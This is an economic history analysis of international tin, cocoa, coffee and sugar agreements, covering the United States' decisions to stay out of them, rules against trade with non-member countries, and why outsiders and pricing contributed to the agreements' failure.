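How much money an agreement loses when a large consumer stays out depends on who finances its stock. The American absence cost the first four tin agreements very little, because only producers had to pay for the stock, but it left the sixth agreement's stock about 4,000 tonnes short. The cocoa stock lost only the levy on cocoa that other outsiders shipped to the United States. The other cocoa importers also had to cover the roughly 12 percent of the budget that the United States would have paid under Article 23 of the 1980 cocoa treaty (United Nations Treaty Series).

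An absent consumer also has no duty to check what it imports, so exporters that members turn away can sell there instead. But it may choose to help. In the late 1950s, heavy Soviet exports of tin, most of it originally from China, threatened the floor price. According to Witzig's *Operation of the International Tin Agreement*, a study for the US Bureau of Mines, the United States treated the metal as Chinese and refused to admit it.

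When the largest consumer stays outside an agreement, the buyer most affected by the agreement's decisions has no vote on them. From September 1968 to December 1969 the tin council restricted exports, although the price was above the floor and the buffer stock had enough cash to buy about 5,000 more tons. The London price rose by about a quarter over those 15 months. The United States could not vote against the restrictions. It had also just stopped selling from its own stockpile at the producers' request, which made tin even scarcer.

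### A stockpile fourteen times the size of the council's

The American government began stockpiling tin just before the Second World War and bought much more during the Korean War. By 1955 it held about 350,000 tonnes, or two years of world consumption. The first tin agreement authorised a buffer stock of 25,000 tonnes. Mallory considers the American stockpile far larger than any rational strategic need, and says the United States stayed out of the first agreement to keep control of its stockpile.

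A State Department official later gave Congress's audit office, the GAO, two further reasons for staying out (*The Fifth International Tin Agreement*, 1976). American governments generally preferred to leave prices to the market, and the steel industry, which used tin to plate cans, thought the agreements favoured producers. Government warehouses held enough tin for almost four years of American consumption, so the steel companies saw no need for a treaty to secure their supply.

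From 1962 the General Services Administration, which managed the stockpile, sold tin that the government no longer thought it needed. The council first asked for a minimum price and a limit on the quantity. The United States accepted neither but reduced its planned sales. In October 1966 it agreed in principle to moderate its sales when they conflicted with the council's operations, and in July 1968 it stopped commercial sales. State Department officials credited a personal appeal by Bolivia's president.

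Sales did not resume until 1973. GAO treated the pause as a cost to the United States, because holding 10,000 tons cost about $4.8 million a year in interest. But the delay proved profitable. By Witzig's price figures, tin averaged about $3,900 a ton in New York in 1970 and $8,900 in 1974. A ton kept for those four years gained almost $5,000 in value and cost less than $2,000 in interest. Nobody could have counted on that price rise in 1968, and American manufacturers paid more for tin in the meantime.

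Even small sales could disturb the tin market. The Spectator (1968) blamed one upset on modest American sales and a one-off 3,000 tons from Thailand, although world consumption was expected to exceed production that year. Traders also knew how much tin the United States could still sell. In June 1975, after 13 years of sales, it held about 207,000 tons and considered all but 40,500 tons surplus.

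### Smith and Schink's comparison

Smith and Schink (1976), in *The International Tin Agreement*, tried to separate the council's effect on the market from that of the American stockpile. They simulated the years of the agreements with and without the council's buffer stock and export controls, and estimated the effect of the American transactions. Witzig reports that the council's operations made only a minor difference, while the American transactions substantially reduced price swings and made producers' income about a third less unstable around its trend.

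They also compared the council's price range with the trend in tin prices, calculated afterwards. Over 19 years the floor averaged more than 18 percent below the trend, while the ceiling averaged only 1.2 percent above it. At a trend price of £1,000, that meant a floor of about £820 and a ceiling of £1,012, so it is not surprising that the floor held and the ceiling often broke.

The stockpile mattered so much partly because the non-communist world used more tin than it produced, about 114,000 long tons more from 1962 to 1968 by Witzig's figures. The United States sold about 93,000 tons in those years, enough to fill four-fifths of the gap. The council bought about 11,500 tonnes more than it sold over the same period, which added to the shortage. When prices rose sharply in 1973 and 1974, American sales were again between two and four times the buffer stock's, depending on the dates used.

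The study has some weaknesses as evidence. GAO quotes the same three conclusions from a report that university researchers prepared for the US Treasury, which opposed joining the agreement. The Commonwealth warned in a review of buffer stock simulations that the results depended heavily on how researchers estimated the underlying trend. Smith and Schink's estimates for copper were among the highest. That criticism applies to the method in general and does not show that their result for tin was wrong.

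An earlier book on the tin agreements, by William Fox, credited the council with steadying prices because prices moved less under the agreements than before. Witzig preferred Smith and Schink's approach, since the relevant comparison is with what would have happened in the same years without the council. The U.S. International Trade Commission also thought the stockpile had contributed substantially to stable prices.

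The finding holds best for years of shortage. By the 1960s the government was no longer buying tin, so the stockpile could lower high prices but not raise low ones. Once tin was in surplus, as it was from 1978, sales from the stockpile would push the price further from its trend.

Smith and Schink also argued that the council had survived because it was weak. Without American sales, it would have needed 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of tin to defend its price ceiling between 1966 and 1974, and they doubted that governments would have paid for so much. A stronger council would also have had to make the price decisions that divided producers from consumers. The United States, the largest outsider, was therefore doing much of what consumers wanted the agreement to do, at its own expense and on its own terms.

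### Inside the tin council, 1976 to 1982

The United States joined the fifth agreement for political reasons. The Treasury and the Interior Department opposed membership, and a task force of government agencies voted against it. The State Department argued that joining would improve relations with developing countries, and President Ford agreed. The Senate approved the treaty 71 to 17 in September 1976.

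The other members changed the treaty to try to bring the United States in. Producers had asked for compulsory contributions from consumers, which for the United States would have needed approval from both houses of Congress instead of the Senate alone. The final text made contributions voluntary for all consumers. It also let the council recommend that producers give member countries priority during a shortage, a clause that the U.S. International Trade Commission thought was aimed at the United States.

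The United States held 257 of the consumers' 1,000 votes, and in its first years on the council it opposed every proposal to raise the price range. The table shows the votes on three of these proposals and recalculates the July 1979 vote shares as if the United States had stayed outside.

| Proposed increase | Consumers voting against | Their votes | Their votes without the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
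| January 1978 (rejected) | United States, West Germany, Japan, Canada, Hungary | 543 | 395 |
| April 1978 (rejected) | United States, West Germany, Japan, United Kingdom, Canada | 603 | 478 |
| July 1979 (passed) | United States, West Germany, United Kingdom | 408 | 207 |

The 1979 increase passed with 408 consumer votes against it, so a simple majority in each group must have been enough. If all the other consumers voted in favour, both 1978 proposals would have passed without the United States. American membership therefore probably changed the result twice. But the United States could not win alone, and it lost in 1979 when Japan did not vote with it.

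These victories had little effect on what Americans paid for tin. In July 1978 the council agreed to a higher range anyway, in return for a promise that producers would ask for nothing more for a year. The floor price rose by 65 percent between 1976 and 1980, and the New York price roughly doubled from 1976 to 1979. The buffer stock had sold all its tin by early 1977. The market price then stayed above the levels at which the manager could buy more, so he had no tin to sell to defend any ceiling.

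The United States also wanted to end export controls. It argued that they discouraged investment, protected inefficient mines and weakened the defence of the ceiling price. Because prices were high, the issue had little practical importance until talks on the sixth agreement began in 1980. The United States then proposed a stock of 70,000 tonnes, with compulsory contributions from producers and consumers and no export controls. Once the stock was full, the price would be free to fall. Producers wanted a stock of 30,000 tonnes and insisted on keeping export controls because they considered them the only reliable defence of the floor price.

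This reversed the American position of 1975 on compulsory contributions. If consumers had paid for half of the 70,000 tonnes in proportion to their consumption, the United States would have owed about 9,400 tonnes, or £66 million at the floor price of July 1982. It had far more surplus tin than that. The United States later offered to accept export controls as a last resort in exchange for a larger stock. The final text kept the controls but provided for a smaller stock than the United States had proposed, and the United States did not join.

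The two sides also argued over votes. Producers proposed giving every member at least 15 votes instead of five, which would have cut the American total from 257 to 201 and the combined total of the United States, Japan and West Germany from 500 to 403. The United States proposed a minimum of one vote, which would have given it 22 more votes and Malaysia, the largest producer, only five more.

The United States kept control of its tin stockpile even after it joined the fifth agreement. Article 43 required members to consult the council about stockpile sales and to avoid disrupting the market where they could. The United States began new auctions in July 1980, limited to 10,000 tonnes a year, and Bolivia accused it of economic aggression. In Multinational Monitor (1982), the head of Malaysia's mining employers' association said American sales in early 1981, when tin was already in surplus,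 had clearly breached Article 43.

The United States did agree to give the council some tin. A law of December 1979 allowed it to contribute up to 5,000 tons, the first contribution that any member had offered in metal. Producers preferred cash, because the price was above the ceiling and the manager would have had to sell the tin at once. The parties took until October 1980 to agree on how to value the tin, and were still arranging a first instalment of 1,500 tonnes late that year.

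Rogers puts total stockpile sales between 1962 and the end of 1989 at 183,706 tonnes. About four-fifths of that had left by June 1975, before the United States joined the council.

### Four refusals on cocoa

The United States helped negotiate the 1972 cocoa agreement but did not sign it. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission, the United States thought that the price range was too high and that export quotas and a buffer stock were unlikely to keep the price within it. It was wrong about the range, because the market price stayed above the ceiling for at least the first two years. But its doubts about the buffer stock were justified, since the manager had no cocoa to sell.

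In the talks on the 1975 agreement, the United States asked for flexible rules that would not disrupt the market or discourage cocoa production and consumption. It again did not join, though it supplied statistics to the cocoa organisation. Producers drew the opposite lesson from these two agreements. The French government told the Sénat that the agreements had achieved little because their price ranges were too low.

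The United States won several points in the 1980 text but still refused it because it objected to the 110-cent buying price and the weak provision for lowering it. This time events supported its objection to the price, which soon proved too high to defend.

The United States was also outside the 1986 cocoa agreement in July 1987, when the head of the cocoa organisation publicly urged it to join. Its reasons for staying out are harder to establish, but the treaty still relied on a buffer stock to defend an agreed price, so the earlier objections applied.

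American buyers bore part of the cost even though the United States stayed out. The 1980 treaty's tables put the U.S. share of cocoa imports at 22.5 percent. If the buffer stock's purchases raised producers' earnings by about $500 million over three years, a cautious estimate, American buyers paid roughly $110 million of it.

The cocoa agreements no longer control prices, but the United States has still stayed out of them. UNCTAD's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2026* (2026) lists 31 states represented at the conference that adopted the newest treaty in February 2026, and the United States is not among them.

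### The American case and the producers' answer

The fullest statement of the American case is an August 1976 memorandum by Paul MacAvoy and David McNicol of the president's Council of Economic Advisers (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *Economic Policy Board*, 1976). They argued that raising prices is an inefficient way to help poor countries, because buyers lose more than sellers gain.

Suppose the price of a commodity rises from $1,000 to $1,100 a ton and sales fall from 100 tons to 97. Buyers pay an extra $9,700 for the 97 tons and lose about $150 in net benefit from the three tons they no longer buy, a total loss of about $9,850. If the three tons came from the highest-cost producers, who made almost no profit on them, sellers gain nearly $9,700, almost all of what buyers lose. But if quotas stop efficient producers from selling tons that cost them only $500 each to produce, sellers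 gain just $8,200, and about a sixth of the buyers' loss benefits nobody.

MacAvoy and McNicol expected this second kind of waste because high-cost producers would vote against losing quota to lower-cost ones. They also pointed out that an agreement with export quotas needs much the same mechanisms as a cartel, including a way to police sellers. By joining one, the American government would be helping foreign producers limit output, which American companies could not agree to do without breaking antitrust law.

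The United States objected less to a buffer stock without quotas. It accepted that a well-run stock could steady prices and might benefit both producers and consumers, but the stock would have to be very large. A Treasury simulation for 1956 to 1973 found that keeping the tin price within 10 percent of its five-year average would have required up to 384,000 tonnes of tin, costing about $800 million. The stock's managers would also face political pressure to resist permanent changes in the market.

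American officials were also not convinced that unstable prices did much harm to development. They cited research by the economist Alasdair MacBean, who found no significant link between unstable export earnings and slow growth. The United States preferred to lend to countries whose export earnings had fallen and to lower tariffs on their goods. Such loans would go to the governments that needed them, whatever they exported, and would not raise prices for consumers.

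The coffee agreement is an example of what consumers might pay. The United States was instrumental in creating it in 1962, according to Daily Coffee News' *The United States Is Withdrawing from the International Coffee Agreement* (2018). Higher prices were officially estimated to have transferred $314 million a year from the United States to coffee producers between 1964 and 1967. The 1962 agreement did not require the producers' governments to spend the money on development.

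Producers could answer that the alternatives were inadequate. MacAvoy and McNicol conceded that aid was insufficient and unlikely to grow much. The French government had defended higher commodity prices in 1972 as "payment for human effort rather than charity pure and simple". The American preference for free markets was also hard to reconcile with a government stockpile that held enough tin to supply the world for months.

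The strongest complaint against the United States was that, as the largest buyer, it helped write the rules and then declined to share the cost. The wish to bring it into the fifth tin agreement helped defeat compulsory contributions from consumers, but the United States left after one term. In cocoa, it won changes to the 1980 text but never joined.

The United States had no obligation to sign a treaty it thought would fail, and other consumers wanted some of the same changes. But the compromise included automatic price cuts that some developed countries had insisted on. These kept Côte d'Ivoire, the largest exporter, out of the agreement, and the United States, the largest importer, still did not join.

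## Rules against trade with non-members in cocoa, coffee and sugar

Tin and cocoa producers outside the agreements sold at the supported price and gave up very little in return. Members had three ways to make staying out less attractive. They could promise not to give non-members better terms than they gave each other, limit how much they bought from non-members, or turn away any shipment without an official certificate. The 1980 cocoa agreement relied mainly on the first rule. The coffee agreement used all three, and the United States, the largest buyer, helped to enforce them.

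### Cocoa drops its import limit

The weakest rule is Article 51 of the 1980 cocoa agreement, in which exporting members promised not to sell to non-members "on terms commercially more favourable" than they offered importing members. Importing members likewise promised not to offer non-members better terms than they offered exporting members. For example, a French importer could not offer Côte d'Ivoire, a non-member, a better price than it would offer Ghana, a member, for the same beans.

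But Côte d'Ivoire needed only the same price as everyone else, which Article 51 allowed. The article also exempted "normal trade practices". It bound governments, but private companies did much of the trading.

The 1975 agreement contained the same promises and added an import limit. Under Article 55, again in the United Nations text, each member had to keep its total yearly imports from non-members at or below their average for 1970 to 1972. The limit fell by half if the market price dropped below the agreement's minimum. It did not apply above the maximum price, because consumers then wanted cocoa from any source. A member that exceeded its limit had to buy less the following year, and one that did so repeatedly could lose its votes.

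The choice of base years made the limit hardest on new producers. Malaysia was not among the countries that brought the agreement into force in 1976, and it had probably exported very little cocoa between 1970 and 1972. Members could have bought more from Malaysia only by buying less from other non-members.

The limit was never seriously tested. Ghana, Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire, Brazil and Cameroon had all joined by October 1976, so there were few outsiders to penalise. The agreement's manager never had to buy cocoa, which suggests the price never fell far enough to halve the limit. Côte d'Ivoire stayed out in 1981, but by then the limit no longer existed.

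Neither treaty explains why negotiators dropped the limit, but the most likely reason is that the 1980 agreement had no export quotas for outsiders to exploit. Members could export as much as they liked, so they needed less protection from outside competitors. The 1975 agreement had tied the limit to quotas by keeping the halved limit in force until members' quotas had risen again. The levy on non-members' cocoa also made outsiders contribute something.

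Keeping the limit would probably have done little to Côte d'Ivoire anyway. Countries outside the 1980 agreement, led by the United States, bought around half a million tonnes of cocoa a year, more than Côte d'Ivoire exported. If European importers had turned away Ivorian cocoa, Americans could have bought it, and Europeans could have bought the Ghanaian and Brazilian cocoa that would otherwise have gone to the United States. Côte d'Ivoire would have had to find new customers and perhaps pay more for shipping, but it would still have sold its crop at close to the world price.

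### Coffee importers close their markets

Coffee members did hold back exports, so they had more to fear from outside producers. Article 45 of the United Nations' *International Coffee Agreement, 1983* (1983) aimed to stop non-members from increasing their exports "at the expense of exporting Members". Whenever quotas were in force, members could import no more from countries that had not belonged to the 1968 agreement than they had on average in the early 1970s.

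The treaty was harsher on countries that left. If a country had belonged to the 1976 agreement but did not join the new one, each importing member could buy at most 70 percent of its average imports from that country between 1976/77 and 1981/82. From October 1984 the percentage depended on how the council divided the quotas, but it could not fall below 70.

Suppose a country exports a million 60-kilogram bags of coffee a year and has always sold all of it to members. Members pay $1.30 a pound, or about $172 a bag, and non-members pay half that. As a member, the country has a quota of 900,000 bags and sells the remaining 100,000 to non-members.

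| | Sold to members | Sold to non-members | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country stays in | 900,000 bags | 100,000 bags | $163 million |
| Country leaves | 700,000 bags | 300,000 bags | $146 million |

Leaving costs this country $17 million a year, about a tenth of its revenue.

Certificates made the limits enforceable. Under Article 43, every export by a member needed a certificate of origin from an agency approved by the coffee organisation, and re-exports needed a separate certificate. While quotas were in force, importing members had to refuse coffee without a valid certificate, except for the amounts they could still buy from non-members. A member that exceeded its quota had 110 percent of the excess deducted from later quotas, and the third time it also lost its votes.

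This system depended on customs officers in the importing countries. A bill before the US Senate Finance Committee in 1983 renewed the president's power to keep out coffee shipped outside the quotas. Without the bill, that power would have expired on 30 September, the day before the new agreement began. Producers could design the quotas, but they needed the US Congress to keep other coffee out of their largest market.

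Almost every large coffee producer belonged to the International Coffee Agreement. Pieterse and Silvis (1988), in *The World Coffee Market and the International Coffee Agreement*, put its coverage at 99 percent of production and about 85 percent of consumption. They call it a producers' cartel with consumer support. Fast-growing producers joined despite their small quotas because, according to Pieterse and Silvis, all the major consumers were members.

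### A second market at half the price

The rules left exporters with coffee they could not sell to members. They could sell it to non-members instead, because under Article 44 those exports "shall not be charged to quotas". The agreements of 1962 and 1968 had already exempted sales to a list of countries where people drank little coffee, mainly in the Eastern bloc and the Middle East, in the hope of creating new demand. These markets were small at first, and in 1961 non-members took about 6 percent of coffee imports.

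Exporters began to need non-member markets much more after July 1975, when a frost killed or badly damaged more than half of Brazil's coffee trees. Prices soared, and growers planted heavily. According to *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli, 1995), Brazil spent $1 billion on replanting, and Colombia planted another 200,000 hectares. The new trees were bearing by the time members reintroduced quotas in 1980. Costa Rica and Guatemala had poor storage, and from 1982 many exporters urgently needed foreign currency to pay their debts.

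| Coffee year (from October) | All exports by members, million bags | Exports to non-members, million bags | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976/77 | 53.3 | 4.6 | 9% |
| 1980/81 | 59.4 | 7.8 | 13% |
| 1981/82 | 63.7 | 9.0 | 14% |
| 1982/83 | 65.8 | 10.5 | 16% |
| 1983/84 | 70.1 | 10.0 | 14% |
| 1984/85 | 68.9 | 11.4 | 17% |

*Figures from Pieterse and Silvis. No quotas were in force in 1976/77.*

Indonesia relied on sales to non-members more than any other exporter did. These sales rose from 117,000 bags in 1979/80 to about 2.6 million in 1984/85, roughly equal to its quota for sales to members. Brazil sold about 1.8 million bags to non-members that year, Guatemala 1.3 million and Mexico 1.0 million. The Soviet Union and its allies bought the most, an estimated 4.3 million bags.

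Without quotas, members and non-members had paid the same price. After quotas returned, the gap grew until non-members were paying half as much as members by mid-1984. An exporter that had filled its quota could only store its remaining coffee or sell it to non-members, so any price that covered the cost of picking and shipping was worth accepting.

In Article 2 of the coffee agreement, exporting members had already promised not to allow sales to non-members on better terms, a promise much like the one in the cocoa treaties. It had so little effect that in April 1985 the coffee organisation adopted a resolution requiring non-members to pay at least as much as members for coffee of similar quality. The price gap between the two groups narrowed, then closed in February 1986, when quotas were no longer in force and a drought in Brazil had raised prices.

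The 1983 agreement also gave exporters a reason to store coffee instead of dumping it. From October 1984, the council was supposed to divide 30 percent of the total quota among exporters based on their stocks. But according to Pieterse and Silvis, members kept bargaining over quotas every year and never applied the automatic formula, so an exporter could not be sure that storing coffee would earn it a larger quota.

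The price gap also made smuggling profitable. Traders bought coffee meant for non-members and brought it back into member countries. This coffee was known in the trade as "tourist coffee", and some estimates put the amount at 3 million bags. If that is a yearly figure, smugglers diverted about a quarter of all sales to non-members and added about 5 percent to members' official imports. At the prices in the earlier example, a smuggler made $86 a bag before paying for freight and false papers.

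Low prices in the non-member market helped hold the agreement together, because a producer that left would have had to sell more of its coffee there, in competition with every other exporter's surplus. But those prices also angered the consuming countries that enforced the rules.

### The quarrel that ended the quotas

Consumers complained that they were subsidising coffee drinkers in the Soviet bloc. Allen Wallis, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in 1986 that the bloc was gaining about $110 million a year. That is a discount of 19 cents a pound on 4.3 million bags. If the bloc had paid half of $1.30 a pound, it would have gained about $370 million. Wallis may have used figures from after the price gap narrowed, or the bloc may have paid more than the lowest prices.

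American officials also accused exporters of delaying shipments to members in order to serve non-members. Pieterse and Silvis found little sign of this in the totals. Between 1980/81 and 1984/85, exporters never fell more than 1.5 percent short of the quota, and in the first year they slightly exceeded it.

The complaint was stronger for particular kinds of coffee. American roasters wanted more mild arabica, but quotas reflected older patterns of trade and left them short. Sales to non-members of "other milds", the group that includes most Central American coffee, rose from 1.0 million bags in 1979/80 to 4.9 million in 1984/85. In July 1989 the German trading company Bernhard Rothfos declared that the agreement had "failed because it was unable to adapt to changing market conditions". In a bulletin quoted in Global Coffee Report's *Information central*, the company accepted that cheap sales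 to non-members were objectionable, but found it intolerable that non-members were getting the coffee that members could not buy.

The Los Angeles Times' *Coffee Plummets on News of Discord at Price Pact Meeting* reported that the United States had already warned that its membership was "in jeopardy". As the agreement neared its end in 1989, American negotiators said they would not join another one unless producers stopped selling more cheaply to non-members. The newspaper's *U.S. Won't Join Coffee Pact Without Key Modifications* reported that some West European governments also opposed extending the agreement as it stood. The talks collapsed in July.

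Bohman and Jarvis (1990), in *The International Coffee Agreement: Economics of the Nonmember Market*, attribute the collapse to disagreement over how to end the discounts. One proposal was to bring sales to non-members under quotas as well. They used a model of the coffee market to show that many exporters had good reason to oppose this unless they received a large share of the new quotas.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose non-members have been paying 65 cents a pound and must now pay $1.30. Foli cites an estimate of 0.19 for the short-run elasticity of demand for coffee, so doubling the price would cut non-members' purchases by about 12 percent, from 11.4 million bags to 10.0 million. Suppose also that exporters divide those 10.0 million bags in proportion to their 1984/85 quotas.

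| Exporter | Share of quotas | Bags sold to non-members, 1984/85 (millions) | Revenue at 65 cents | Revenue at $1.30 under the new quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 4.6% | 2.6 | $221 million | $79 million |
| Brazil | 30.5% | 1.8 | $156 million | $524 million |
| Guatemala | 3.4% | 1.3 | $108 million | $58 million |
| Mexico | 3.6% | 1.0 | $88 million | $62 million |
| Colombia | 16.1% | 0.9 | $79 million | $277 million |
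| All exporters | 100% | 11.4 | $980 million | $1,718 million |

Exporters as a group would have earned much more, but Indonesia would have lost nearly two-thirds of its revenue from non-members. The Soviet bloc was short of foreign currency and might have cut its purchases more sharply. If non-members had halved their purchases, exporters as a group would have gained nothing, and Indonesia would have earned only $45 million.

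Brazil gains in both cases, yet the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Try to Save Coffee Prices Pact* described the dispute as mainly between Brazil and the United States. This is probably because Brazil was also defending its quota share. In 1986 seven other producers asked for larger quotas, and consuming countries supported them. Brazil refused to accept a smaller share, and members could not agree to restore quotas that year even though prices had fallen far enough to allow it.

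The discounts and the dispute over shares both arose because quotas had not kept up with production, which left Indonesia and the Central American countries with coffee they were not allowed to sell to members. Larger quotas for them would have reduced the cheap sales, but also the shares of Brazil and other established exporters.

Later negotiations also suggest that the discounts were not the only obstacle. The Los Angeles Times' *Grounds for a Price War* reported that negotiators had worked out "universal quotas" that would cover sales to non-members. By early 1993 producers were offering to ban sales below the agreed price. Quill (1994), in *The Failure of International Commodity Agreements*, says there was still no deal, partly because producers could not agree on how to divide the market but mostly because consuming countries, above all the United States, were reluctant. By then the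 price had fallen to its lowest level in twenty years.

In September 1993, 28 producing countries formed an association of their own and agreed to withhold a percentage of all the coffee they had ready for export. The rule applied to every destination, so exporters had no reason to sell more cheaply to one group of buyers. The price rose from less than 70 cents a pound in October 1993 to more than a dollar in May 1994. Foli still doubted the plan could keep prices stable for long.

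### Sugar and a subsidised outsider

Sugar producers had learned in the 1930s that non-members could undo an agreement's cuts by expanding their own output. Under the Chadbourne Agreement of 1931, producers in Cuba, Java and five European countries cut their output. Quill says producers elsewhere quickly replaced it, so the agreement in effect moved production from members to non-members. The members abandoned the agreement in 1935.

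The 1953 sugar agreement had a better design. Importing countries joined and helped enforce the export quotas, and Brazil and Peru, the main producers missing at the start, joined three years later. The 1977 agreement also relied on export quotas, but the European Community stayed outside while its subsidised exports grew.

Quotas would have restricted the very exports that the Community was paying to increase.

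An import limit works by forcing non-members to sell at a lower price, and an export subsidy can cancel that effect. Suppose a government guarantees its growers 20 cents a pound for sugar and the world price is 10 cents, so it pays a subsidy of 10 cents on each pound exported. If members then refuse the sugar and other buyers will pay only 8 cents, the subsidy rises to 12 cents. Growers still receive 20 cents and have no reason to plant less. On exports of a million tonnes a year, the increase costs the government about $44 million, which may eventually persuade it to stop, but only if taxpayers or ministers object.

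The subsidy also shields outside growers from low prices, which normally limit how much outsiders produce. Low prices eventually closed high-cost tin mines everywhere, but growers with a guaranteed price can keep producing through a slump, so members defending a price have to make all the cuts themselves.

Members did not renew the sugar quotas in 1984. Pieterse and Silvis say this was because the agreement covered too little of the world market. They mention it only in passing in a study of coffee, so their remark is weak evidence of how much the Community's absence contributed.

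### When the rules hurt outsiders

Penalties on outsiders worked best when the main buyers belonged to the agreement. Non-members bought enough cocoa to take Côte d'Ivoire's whole crop at about the world price. They also bought a lot of coffee, but paid much less for it because members were already selling them their surplus. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on the price an outsider can get from the remaining buyers, as well as how much they will take.

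Members also had to know where each shipment came from. The Official Journal's *Economic and control rules of the International Cocoa Agreement 1980* (1981) required certificates for cocoa that members sold, with official stamps on consignments of 50 kilograms or more. The rules also covered cocoa in the first stages of processing, counting a tonne of cocoa butter, for example, as 1.33 tonnes of beans. But they applied only to products made entirely from cocoa beans, unless the council added others. A factory in a non-member country could therefore turn Ivorian beans into chocolate and sell it in France without a certificate. The coffee agreement made this harder because it covered roasted and instant coffee as well as beans.

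Even good certificates could not stop goods from coming back through other countries. The more quotas raised the price for members, the more a smuggler could earn by diverting cheap coffee through any non-member port. Members could reduce the incentive to smuggle by narrowing the price gap, but a producer would then have lost less by leaving.

Importing governments had to keep enforcing the rules even though their own consumers paid the higher price. The United States enforced them for coffee while it wanted political stability in Latin America. By 1989 it would no longer do so on the existing terms, and producers could not police the American market without its help.

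## How far outsiders caused the agreements to fail

In this comparison, an agreement fails when it can no longer support the price, whether or not its organisation survives. Brazil's tin exports and the European Community's sugar exports grew while members restricted theirs, but this does not prove that outsiders caused the tin and sugar agreements to fail. The tin council was also using borrowed money to defend a high price, and the coffee quotas collapsed even though nearly every large grower was a member.

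### The case for blaming outsiders

A year after the tin default, Prest concluded in *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (IDS Bulletin, 1986) that commodity agreements must control a high proportion of production to survive. Prest also named realistic pricing as a condition, so the article only partly supports the claim that outsiders caused the agreements to fail.

The World Bank's 2025 review of a century of agreements puts more weight on outside producers. It argues that agreements undermined themselves when they raised prices, because higher prices encouraged production elsewhere, rewarded members who broke their quotas, and led buyers to use less or switch to substitutes. The review names Brazil as a cause of failure in tin and Vietnam in coffee, and says new producers took market share from the sugar agreement. It also links the cocoa agreements' shortage of money to the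 absence of Côte d'Ivoire and the United States, but Côte d'Ivoire was absent only from the 1980 agreement and belonged to those of 1975 and 1986.

The review also lists 22 schemes that began before 1946. By its account, growing output elsewhere hurt about six of them. For example, Britain limited rubber exports from Malaya and Ceylon under the Stevenson Plan of 1922 to 1928. The price rose, growers elsewhere expanded, and the British colonies lost market share. But the Second World War ended or disrupted at least five of the schemes, and a 1933 wheat agreement broke down within a year because of weak monitoring and a bumper harvest.

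Several schemes that the World Bank counts as successes had a limited task. Four copper exporters sold off the stocks left from the First World War between 1918 and 1924, and two tin exporters did the same in the early 1920s. These schemes did not have to hold the price up for decades, so outsiders had little time to open new mines in response.

### What the dollar did to the tin council

The economists Ronald Anderson and Christopher Gilbert pointed to a different cause in their 1988 article *Commodity Agreements and Commodity Markets*. According to Rogers, they argued that the floor price for tin might have held if the dollar had kept rising against the pound.

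The council's floor price followed the dollar but its loans were mostly in pounds, so the exchange rate changed how much it could borrow against its tin. Suppose the floor is worth $12,000 a tonne, the manager holds 40,000 tonnes, and banks will lend 75 percent of the tin's value.

| Dollars per pound | Floor price in pounds | Value of the tin | Most the banks will lend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | £12,000 | £480 million | £360 million |
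| 1.20 | £10,000 | £400 million | £300 million |
| 1.50 | £8,000 | £320 million | £240 million |

At $1.20 to the pound, the manager has borrowed the full £300 million. If the pound falls to $1.00, he can borrow another £60 million and buy 5,000 more tonnes. If the pound instead rises to $1.50, he has to raise £60 million, even though the dollar price of tin has not changed.

The stronger dollar also raised the cost of new tin in pounds, which Mallory counts among the drains on the council's resources. But the manager had bought most of his tin by the end of 1982. Between July 1982 and early 1985, the floor price in pounds rose by about £3,000 a tonne, adding roughly £150 million to the value of 50,000 tonnes already in stock. The 9,142 tonnes he bought in 1983 and 1984 cost at most £27 million more than they would have at the old exchange rate. On balance, the strong dollar kept the council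 going until the pound recovered in the spring of 1985.

Rogers also says that supply and demand were back in balance by 1982. The manager's purchases fit this if the balance came late in the year, since he bought more than 50,000 tonnes in 1982 but only about 9,000 in the next two years combined. However, the balance depended on export controls. Members mined about 45,000 tonnes less in 1984 than in 1981, and much of that output could have returned if the council had lifted the controls.

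The exchange rate explains the timing of the council's failure better than its cause. The dollar could not rise forever, and a council with less debt could have survived the dollar's fall. Mallory also treats the currency movement as the final trigger and traces the underlying trouble to the late 1960s. The third tin agreement, negotiated in 1965, had added the aim of raising producers' export earnings and allowed the council to borrow against its tin.

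By a rough estimate, outsiders added £300 million to the council's burden, which is a third of its gross liabilities and about as much as it owed the banks. If Brazil had kept its exports at their 1981 level and nobody else had filled the gap, the council would have had about 25,000 fewer tonnes to keep off the market by October 1985. That tin was worth about £230 million at the average prices Rogers gives for each year. If the absent governments had paid their shares of the buffer stock, the council would also have had money for another 10,000 tonnes, or about £70 million at the floor price of July 1982.

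Outsiders therefore made a large difference, but the extra money might only have delayed the default. Rogers suggests that a less able buffer stock manager would have run out of money earlier and left far smaller debts. A richer council could likewise have defended the same price for longer and ended up with even more tin.

### A price above the long-run level

Rogers's own explanation is that the council held the price above the level the market could support in the long run. A buffer stock can smooth price swings, but members increasingly wanted it to raise their earnings as well. The conflict between these aims did little harm while prices were trending upwards.

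Demand for tin was weak. The world used about as much in 1980 (175,000 tonnes) as in 1929 (174,100 tonnes), and tinplate's share of tin use in six large consuming countries fell from 39 percent in 1976 to 28 percent in 1986. The high price was only part of the reason. The World Bank's *The rise and collapse of international supply management* notes that technical advances were making aluminium a better substitute for tin. Consumption had risen to only 187,800 tonnes by 1988, although the price had collapsed and the world economy was strong. Since the much lower price brought back so few buyers, the supported price had probably not driven many away.

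The effect of the council's high price on supply is harder to separate from the effect of outsiders, because a high price also makes new mines outside the agreement profitable. But Brazil's tin could be mined profitably at much lower prices. Brazil produced more in 1987 than in 1985, and 44,000 tonnes in 1988, although the price was still far below its level before the default. Much of Brazil's growth therefore came from rich deposits that would have attracted miners without the council's help.

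That cheap tin also lowered the price the market could support in the long run. A floor price that was sustainable when Brazil mined 7,000 tonnes a year could become too high when it mined 26,000. So a high price encouraged outside production, which made that price harder to defend.

Lowering the price floor would probably have helped the tin council more than bringing Brazil in. If the council had lowered its floor in 1982 and kept lowering it with the market, it could have bought much less tin and stayed solvent with Brazil outside, though it would still have lost money on the tin it already owned. A lower floor would also have given high-cost producers such as Malaysia less reason to stay. If Brazil had joined and the floor had stayed where it was, the council would still have had the surplus that built up before Brazil's expansion. Brazil might not have kept to its quota either, judging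 by how fast its output grew after it agreed to limit exports in 1987.

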